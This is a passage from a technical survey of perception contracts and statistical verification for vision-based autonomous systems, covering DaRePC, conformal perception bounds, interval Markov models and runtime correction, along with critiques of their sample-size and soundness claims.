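A fixed margin around each counterexample gives a better limit. Suppose the true values and the estimates are scaled so that every pair lies in a $d$-dimensional box with sides of length 1. This requires bounded estimates, which the engineer can ensure by clipping them before they reach the controller. The distance between two pairs is their largest difference in any coordinate. The learner must exclude every pair closer than $\eta$ to any negative example.

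Every new counterexample must then be at least $\eta$ away from all the earlier ones. Cut each side of the box into $\lfloor 1/\eta \rfloor + 1$ equal intervals, which are all shorter than $\eta$. Two pairs in the same small cell are closer than $\eta$, so each cell contains at most one counterexample. The number of counterexamples is therefore at most

$$\left(\lfloor 1/\eta \rfloor + 1\right)^d.$$

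For $\eta = 0.1$ and $d = 4$, the limit is $11^4 = 14{,}641$ rounds. Perceptor's lane-tracking study has $d = 4$ because each pair consists of two true values and two estimates. Perceptor averaged 33 seconds per round in the safe cells of its slowest lane-tracking experiment, so 14,641 rounds would take between five and six days for one cell. A margin of 0.01 would allow about 104 million rounds. The limit grows so quickly with the dimension that it is useful mainly as a proof that the loop ends.

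The learner can follow this rule if every positive example is at least $\eta$ away from every pair that breaks the invariant, and if the learner's formulas can cut boxes out of a contract. A candidate that contains all the positive examples then always exists, and the loop ends with a correct contract. The distance condition corresponds to the margin in DaRePC's theorem.

The learner can't follow the rule when a positive example lies too close to the unsafe pairs. Suppose a vehicle at 0.5 once received the estimate 0.02, which is safe because the vehicle moved to 0.49. The solver may return the negative example $(0.5, -0.02)$, which is only 0.04 away. With $\eta = 0.1$, the learner can't exclude a full margin around the negative example and still admit the positive one.

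The engineer can let the loop stop here and report the two pairs. The loop then always ends with either a contract or evidence that the module has come within $\eta$ of a dangerous estimate. A smaller margin would let the search continue, but it could take many more rounds.

Relaxing the invariant can also increase the distance between the possible state-estimate pairs and the unsafe ones. In the running example without glare, a relaxation threshold $\rho$ of 0.2 is just enough for a contract to exist, but it leaves no clearance because a vehicle at 0.2 may receive an estimate of zero, and any lower estimate would move it further out than the threshold allows. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 puts every possible pair at least 0.05 from the unsafe ones.

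### An inner loop that refits and an outer loop that splits cells

Perceptor changes only the contract, while DaRePC changes the cells and the environments after every failure. Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, use two loops and run the outer one only when the inner one fails. Their problem involves no perception, and they replace a known continuous system with a finite model whose runs stay within a user-set error of the real ones. The user can set a different error in different parts of the state space.

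The inner loop starts from a division of the state space into cells. Each cell has a representative point and a surrounding region, which is the cell scaled up by some factor. The learner chooses the factors so that the sampled states in each region move into the region of the next representative point. A solver then looks for a state that breaks this rule. If it finds one, it adds the state to the samples and the learner tries again.

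If no factors fit the samples, the outer loop takes over. It splits only the cell where the attempt failed and all the cells that lead to it. In one test with 300 starting cells, the inner loop failed at one cell, and the splits increased the total to 358. The second attempt succeeded in 21 seconds, compared with 69 for the first, because it reused the results for the unaffected cells. DaRePC cannot confine changes this way, since a failure in one cell shrinks the environments for all of them.

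The division of labour works because the inner loop's solver can prove when no candidate satisfies the constraints. The factors are real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidates, but the shape of each region is fixed and the constraints are linear in the factors. A learner whose trees can grow without limit can't prove that every candidate fails.

Coppola and colleagues prove that a suitable finite model exists, at any resolution the user asks for, if runs that start close together stay close and the system either settles at a stable equilibrium or leaves the region within a bounded time. This doesn't imply that the algorithm finds the model, and they claim termination only in certain special cases. They state that the algorithm may run forever near an equilibrium, although any answer it returns is right.

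A simple system shows why. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees about the equilibrium and moves it a fifth closer. A square cell centred on the equilibrium with half-width $w$ has its corners at distance $1.41w$. After one step, each corner lands on an axis at distance $1.13w$, outside the square. The same happens to a square of any size, so neither scaling nor splitting helps. A disc would work immediately. Coppola and colleagues propose more flexible shapes, or a model that allows several next states near the equilibrium.

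The solver can also fail to finish. Coppola and colleagues warn that Z3's search for a counterexample may not terminate for systems described by polynomials.

### Stopping at a region too small to use

A guarantee of termination doesn't ensure that the answer is useful. DaRePC's theorem guarantees a set of environments that contains the nominal one, and that set can be tiny. How much survives depends partly on how fast the loop shrinks it. In the running example with vehicles starting anywhere in the lane, the largest safe range of glare is 0 to 0.4. Suppose that the verifier and the contract are exact and that each shrink keeps a fixed fraction of the range:

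| Fraction kept | Shrinks | Glare covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 75% | 4 | 0 to 0.316 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 to 0.387 |
| 99% | 92 | 0 to 0.397 |

Li and colleagues used 40,000 samples for each AutoLand contract, so 92 shrinks would take about 3.7 million images. Shrinking the range quickly and then growing it back takes fewer. After two halvings, the engineer knows that 0.25 passes and 0.5 fails. Bisecting that gap five times gives 0.398, after seven refits in total.

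This works in the example because less glare is never worse. AutoLand's safe environments had a hole in the middle, so no single threshold describes them. In that case, the engineer could add the removed patches back one at a time and keep those for which the proof still succeeds.

The same problem arises when a loop drops states. In full glare, the iteration that approaches a half-width of 0.7 never stops, while a loop that tried smaller sets at random might stop at 0.2, which is also invariant. In a learner-solver loop, the trivial answer is a contract that contains only the recorded safe pairs, which passes the solver's check because each of those pairs preserves the invariant. A large enough decision tree can come close to this contract by enclosing each recorded pair in its own tiny box. The loop would then end with a correct contract that almost any new image would violate.

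The engineer can guard against trivial answers by fixing the smallest useful region before the loop starts, for example glare up to at least 0.3 and initial cells no narrower than 0.01. If each shrink keeps 90% of the range, the twelfth takes it below 0.3, and the loop stops and reports failure. The loop therefore ends within a known number of steps, without any assumption about margins or convergence. However, it can now end with neither a contract nor a counterexample, which leaves the question open at the chosen size. The engineer then has to find out separately whether the cause is a loose verifier, a crude contract or a thin safety margin.

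## What a finished loop certifies

Suppose DaRePC stops and returns a contract $M$ with a set of environments $\tilde E$. The verifier has then proved that a run stays in $R$ if every estimate in that run lies in $M$. The samples give only an approximate rate at which the module's output lies in $M$.

Li and colleagues keep these results separate for DaRePC. Their soundness theorem concerns the loop with $M$ in place of the module, and they add that the real system is safe if the module conforms. The DaReLPC paper separates them less clearly. Li and colleagues define a Lyapunov perception contract as one that contains every estimate in every covered state and environment, and they claim in a theorem that the algorithm returns such a contract. But the proposition before it gives only a conformance rate, which holds with a chosen confidence, and a rate of 90%, for example, does not meet the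 definition.

The proved part also covers less than "safe landing" suggests. The AutoLand equations leave out wind, and the proof applies only if the aircraft starts with its heading within 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees) of the runway's and its speed within 0.01 m/s of 10 m/s. With Perceptor, the engineer would also need to know which contracts the tool accepted without a completed proof.

### Where the sample size comes from

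DaRePC's formula for the number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Let $p$ be the true conformance rate and $\hat p$ the rate measured on $n$ independent random draws of a state and an environment. If the engineer fixes the contract before the draws, the inequality limits the chance that the measured rate is too high by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \epsilon) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

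Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable risk $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives $-2n\epsilon^2 = \ln\delta$, so

$$n = \frac{-\ln\delta}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

AutoLand's settings give the 34,500 samples mentioned earlier. For DroneRace, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so $n = 4.605/0.0008$, or about 5,756, which matches the published figure. The sample count is much more sensitive to precision than to confidence. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it, while cutting $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds only a third.

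Li and colleagues rounded the AutoLand sample size up to 40,000, which narrows the gap to 0.93 percentage points. The measured 92.4% would then support a true rate of at least 91.4% with 99.9% confidence, but there are three reasons not to take that result at face value.

### Testing a contract on the data that shaped it

Hoeffding's inequality requires a contract that does not depend on the samples, but DaRePC draws the samples first and fits the contract to them. Quantile regression chooses the radius so that 91% of the samples fall inside the ball, so finding about 91% of them there does not test the contract.

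In an extreme case, the states are divided into 3,450 narrow cells with ten samples in each, and each cell's radius is set to the largest error among its ten samples. All 34,500 samples then lie inside the contract, and the formula gives a true rate of at least 99%. But the next image from a cell has a one in eleven chance of having a larger error than all ten samples, so the true rate is about 91%.

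The size of the overstatement depends on how much freedom the fit has. If the centre is fixed in advance and one radius serves every state, the same formula remains valid, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the gap for all radii at once. DaRePC fits both the centre and the radius as functions of the state, so that result doesn't apply. With simple functions and 40,000 samples the overstatement is probably small, but the formula doesn't give its size.

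An engineer can fix this by drawing a new test set once the contract and the environments are final. The inequality then applies exactly, however the contract was built. The AutoLand target needs 34,500 new images, and the engineer can use them only once, because adjusting the contract after it fails the test turns the test set into fitting data.

With recorded data, the engineer has to reserve the test set before the loop starts and make it larger than the final test needs, because the loop discards environments as it runs. In the experiment with 80,000 recorded samples, each shrink removed about 4% of them. After 12 shrinks, 61% of a reserved set would still fall inside the final environments, so the engineer would have to reserve about 56,000 samples to end up with 34,500, leaving 24,000 for all the fitting.

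### Refitting after every failure

The AutoLand run took 12 refinements, so DaRePC fitted 13 contracts. Even with fresh test data for each fit, each contract would have a 0.1% risk of overstating its conformance by more than one percentage point, and the risk that at least one of the 13 does so could reach 1.3%.

A contract that passes the correctness check is also more likely than average to come from a sample that missed the module's worst estimates, because such samples produce tighter contracts, and tighter contracts pass more easily. If no conforming contract could pass at any stage, the loop could finish only with a nonconforming one, whatever value of $\delta$ the engineer had chosen.

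A risk budget deals with this. To hold the total risk at 0.1%, give each of the 13 fits a risk of $0.001/13$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(13/0.001)}{2\times 0.01^2} \approx 47{,}400.$$

That is 47,400 fresh samples per fit and about 616,000 in all, compared with 34,500 for a single test at the end. With the 40,000 samples per fit that Li and colleagues used, the correction widens the gap only from 0.93 to 1.09 points, so 92.4% would still meet the 90% target if the samples were fresh.

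The engineer rarely knows the number of rounds beforehand. One solution is to allow the $k$-th fit a risk of $\delta/(k(k+1))$, since these risks sum to at most $\delta$ however long the loop runs. The thirteenth fit would then need about 60,600 samples.

Reusing recorded data adds another bias, because the shrink step removes the environments whose recorded estimates were worst. Suppose there are 100 patches of lighting conditions, each with 100 samples, and the module's true conformance is 90% in every patch. The measured rates will scatter around 90% by chance, with a standard deviation of three points. Dropping the 20 patches with the lowest rates raises the average of the rest to about 91%, although the remaining conditions are no better than those dropped. Fresh samples from the 80 remaining patches would average about 90%.

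### One image or a whole landing

The safety proof requires every estimate in a run to lie inside the contract, but the conformance rate is measured per image. At 90% per image, the share of runs that conform from start to finish could be as high as 90% if the bad estimates are all in the same 10% of runs, or zero if every run contains one.

The 30 simulated AutoLand test landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 29,590 lay inside the contract. The other 410 or so averaged about 14 per landing. If such misses occurred independently at every step, a run of 1,000 steps would have about one chance in a million of staying inside the contract throughout. Real misses come in clusters, so the true share of such runs is surely higher, but the published counts don't show what it is. All 30 aircraft landed safely, but for any run with a miss, the evidence of safety is the simulation, not the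 proof.

The measured conformance rate also depends on how states are sampled. In the running example with walls at an offset of 3, the vehicles might all stay within 0.3 of the centre, which is a tenth of the space. A contract that conforms on 90% of uniformly drawn states could then be wrong in every state that a vehicle visits.

Treating a whole run as one sample solves both problems. The engineer draws an initial state and an environment, runs the closed loop, and counts the run as conforming only if every estimate lies inside the contract. If 90 fresh runs all conform, the engineer can conclude with 99% confidence that at least 95% of such runs conform, since $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01. The correctness proof then implies, with the same confidence, that at least 95% of such runs are safe.

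For a fixed controller and a fixed way of drawing runs, ninety safe runs would support the same 95% with no contract and no verifier. The contract is useful for other reasons. It comes with reachable sets, which bound where the aircraft will be at each moment, and it gives the engineer a specification for testing a replacement network. It also reveals near misses, such as a landing with 14 bad estimates, which a count of safe landings would record as a success.

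### Cells that passed under an earlier contract

DaRePC doesn't recheck cells that have passed, so its claim that the final contract is correct for the whole initial set depends on each new contract lying inside the previous one. Refitting does not guarantee this, as a small example shows.

Suppose the vehicle in the running example takes one step from anywhere in the lane, and the perception error depends only on the conditions. Half the samples come from glare, with an error of $-1.4$. A tenth come from fog, with $-0.6$, and the rest from wet roads, with $+0.8$. The contract is centred on the average error, and its radius is the distance from there to the furthest error. DaRePC has already split the lane into a left half, which is safe for errors from $-2$ to 1, and a right half, which is safe for errors from $-1$ to 2.

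| Contract | Conditions covered | Errors allowed | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | glare, fog, wet road | $-1.68$ to 0.8 | passes | fails |
| New | fog, wet road | $-0.6$ to 1.64 | would fail | passes |

The left half passes under the old contract, and DaRePC drops it from the queue. The right half fails, so DaRePC splits it, removes glare and refits. Without glare, the average error rises from $-0.44$ to $0.52$, and the ball shifts with it. Both parts of the right half pass, the queue is empty, and DaRePC returns the new contract. That contract allows an error of 1.64 at the left edge, which could move a vehicle there to $-1.32$, outside the lane.

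The real vehicle is safe here because the old contract also covered fog and wet roads, and its proof for the left half still applies. In general, if every contract conformed fully in the environments it was fitted to, the system would be safe even if the returned contract were incorrect. But an engineer who uses the returned contract as a specification could accept a new network with an error of 1.5 on wet roads, and a vehicle at the left edge would then move to $-1.25$. A fresh conformance test of the final contract doesn't help, because the proof for the left half used a different contract.

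The simplest repair is the final recheck described earlier. If a cell fails it, the engineer splits the cell, shrinks the environments, refits and checks all the cells again. The argument that DaRePC terminates on closed and bounded initial sets still holds because every failure splits a cell and shrinks the environments. The recheck adds at most 13 reachable-set computations to the AutoLand result, because twelve failures turn one initial cell into 13. DaReLPC does not have this fault because it checks the whole region after every refit.

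In the example, the recheck would make the engineer give up the wet road, which has the larger of the two remaining errors. Intersecting the contracts avoids that loss. The estimates that both contracts allow have errors from $-0.6$ to 0.8. This smaller contract is correct for both halves because each half passed with a larger one, so no cell needs a second check. But the intersection excludes every estimate that any one contract excluded, so two contracts that each miss 10% of the estimates may together miss 20%. The engineer can measure the actual figure with one fresh test set.

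Li and colleagues observed nested contracts only over AutoLand's first six shrinks, and the published result took 12.

### What a returned counterexample proves

DaRePC returns a counterexample when a cell's reachable set lies wholly outside $R$ at some step. The proof that the counterexample is real assumes full conformance. With partial conformance, we can conclude only that every run from the cell that obeys the contract up to that step violates the requirement. A run with an estimate that breaks the contract may leave the reachable set and be safe.

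This matters most for the nominal environment. A contract with a 90% target may leave out 9% of the samples, including all the nominal ones. Suppose a vehicle near the right-hand edge must be within 0.6 of the centre after one step. In the nominal conditions, which supply 5% of the samples, perception is exact and the vehicle arrives at 0.5. In all other conditions the error is between $-1$ and $-0.5$, and the vehicle arrives beyond 0.7. A contract fitted to the majority excludes the nominal estimates as outliers, so the whole reachable set lies outside the requirement. DaRePC then stops and reports a counterexample, although removing more environments could have led to a proof.

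One simulated run from the cell in the nominal environment is enough to test a counterexample. If that run violates the requirement, shrinking the set of environments can't help. The 30 failed landings that Li and colleagues simulated from their returned cell show that the system is unsafe there. But they drew the environments at random from the returned set, so the failures don't by themselves rule out a safe landing in the nominal environment.

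### Conformal bounds on whole runs

Conformal prediction can replace the per-image rate with a guarantee for the whole run. Suppose an engineer has $N$ recorded scores and draws one more in the same way. The new score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the $k$-th smallest recorded score is at most $1 - k/(N+1)$, whatever the distribution of scores.

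Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, apply this to perception error in four steps:

1. Run the controller $N$ times from random initial states and record the true states and the estimates.
2. Divide the states into $m$ regions.
3. For each run and each region, take as the score the largest error while the system was in that region.
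4. For an overall risk $\alpha$, bound the error in each region by the quantile of its scores at level $1-\alpha/m$.

The risks of the $m$ regions add up to at most $\alpha$, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$ a new run stays within its bounds from start to finish, and the worst-case reachable set computed from those bounds contains the whole run.

Each score already covers a whole run, so the risk is divided among regions instead of time steps. With $\alpha = 5\%$, five regions need at least 99 recorded runs, whereas a separate bound for each of 1,000 steps would need at least 19,999. Adding regions lets the bound follow the error more closely, but each region then gets a smaller share of the risk and a stricter quantile.

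Waite and colleagues search for the regions that should help the verifier most. One of their criteria gives extra weight to regions that the system visits often. Another also multiplies the weight by 0.9 at every time step, so that early errors count most. Geng and colleagues later let the regions take unequal shares of the risk. When a reachable set straddles a border between regions, the verifier has to follow a separate branch for each side, and the branches multiply. Geng and colleagues' algorithm merges overlapping branches, which makes the sets looser but keeps the computation feasible.

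Like DaRePC's bounds, these are vulnerable to refitting. The proof covers regions fixed in advance, but Waite and colleagues define their search for regions over the calibration runs themselves. An engineer who wants the full guarantee should fix the regions first and then set the bounds with new runs. The method also assumes that the recorded runs used the same controller as the final system, so a redesigned controller needs new runs.

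The probability $1-\alpha$ is also an average over possible sets of recorded runs, so a particular set may give a lower probability. If the bound for a region is the largest of 99 scores, a new run stays within it 99% of the time on average, but there is about a 5% chance that the recorded runs give a bound that holds for less than 97% of new runs.

### Allowing bad estimates at a known rate

A perception contract treats an estimate as either permitted or impossible. The alternative is to include bad estimates in the model and compute how likely they are to cause a failure. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* does this with an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each move between states has a range of possible probabilities.

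The method divides the states into tiles and the possible estimates into bins. It records many estimates in each tile and uses them to compute a confidence interval for the probability of each bin. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of meeting the requirement over all bin probabilities within those intervals. With confidence $1-\alpha$ over the recorded data, the system meets the requirement with probability at least $1-\beta$. The proof accounts for partial conformance, so the engineer doesn't have to assume full conformance.

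In a test with a simulated agent that had to reach a point without hitting two barriers, the method used 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. With 95% confidence in the model, the agent's probability of success was at least 69% from the far corner and at least 84% from a closer start. These bounds are loose, since the agent succeeded in every run in four sets of 1,000 simulations under unchanged conditions.

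Tile size has a large effect on the guaranteed probability, which rose in a separate comparison from 3.6% with tiles one unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. The 99.98% figure is hard to reconcile with the 69% to 84% reported for tiles of the same width, and it may refer to a different start.

### When conditions change after the proof

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only while the sampling distribution stays the same in use. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a step for when it changes. The engineer records estimates in the new environment and calculates, for each tile, which estimate probabilities are plausible given the new data. The share of these that falls inside the old intervals is the confidence that the old model still applies to that tile. The median over all tiles is the confidence for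 the whole system.

That figure was between 0.65 and 0.78 for the four unchanged data sets, and zero for ten shifted ones. The separation is perfect, but the cases were easy, because the agent succeeded in at most half its runs in the shifted environments and in 2.5% in the worst one. The researchers left out smaller shifts, which they could not label with certainty as inside or outside the model, although an engineer would most want to catch those.

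The median is a doubtful choice for safety. In the running example, glare changes nothing within 0.6 of the centre, which is 60% of the lane. If the model were built without glare and then tested in full glare, the median tile confidence would stay the same, even though vehicles at the edge could leave the lane. Using the lowest tile confidence would catch this, but the researchers found that tiles with little data then dominate the result. Their formal guarantee for new environments is meant for the lowest confidence.

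Both parts of the method also assume that the environment takes a new random value at every step. Suppose one day in ten has full glare, which biases every estimate that day. Under a model with independent steps, the probability of five biased estimates in a row is one in 100,000, but they happen on one day in ten. The engineer would need a separate model for each lasting condition, as in the earlier example of low sun and fog.

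The approach also needs a lot of data. The agent in the test needed 200 estimates in each of its 576 tiles, and an aircraft with six variables and 20 tiles per variable would have 64 million tiles.

### Working backwards from the estimate

The vehicle can't check the contract while driving, because checking whether an estimate $y$ lies in $M(x)$ requires the true state $x$. Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards to the states that could have produced the estimate, which they call the preimage of the contract:

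$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

If the module conforms, the true state is always in this set.

In the running example with full glare, the preimage of a zero estimate consists of the positions within 0.2 of the centre and those at least 0.7 to either side. No state in the lane allows an estimate of 4, so its preimage is empty and a module that produces it has certainly broken the contract. Most violations are harder to detect. For example, a vehicle at 0.5 should never receive an estimate of zero, because the contract allows an error of at most 0.2 there, but the estimate looks normal because the contract allows it at other positions.

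The vehicle's recent history narrows the set of possible states. If the vehicle was within 0.6 of the centre one step ago, it can now be at most 0.4 from it, which rules out both outer pieces. If the preimage and the states the vehicle could have reached ever share no states, the contract must have failed at some point.

For their simulated tests of cruise control and lane keeping, Miao and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, to predict the true state from the estimate, rather than inverting a verified contract. The training data were 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates, collected over three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather. Running the network repeatedly gives a set of possible states, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them that still lies in the safe invariant.

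Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All were safe with perfect perception, but with the real module only the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. They report that the logs of the remaining 12 showed true states outside the predicted sets.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data, so the successful runs very probably had misses too. The correction recovered all 15 unsafe scenarios with a simple kinematic steering law, 12 of 15 with a version of the Stanley controller, and only 6 of 15 with a version of pure pursuit, which steers towards a point ahead on the path. The module and weather were the same for all three, so either pure pursuit led the car into states where the predicted sets were worse, or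 it tolerated the same misses less well. The risk function may also be responsible, since Miao and colleagues tuned its weights by trial and error to fit their assumption that any action safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Counting the misses in the 33 recovered runs too would help to separate these explanations.
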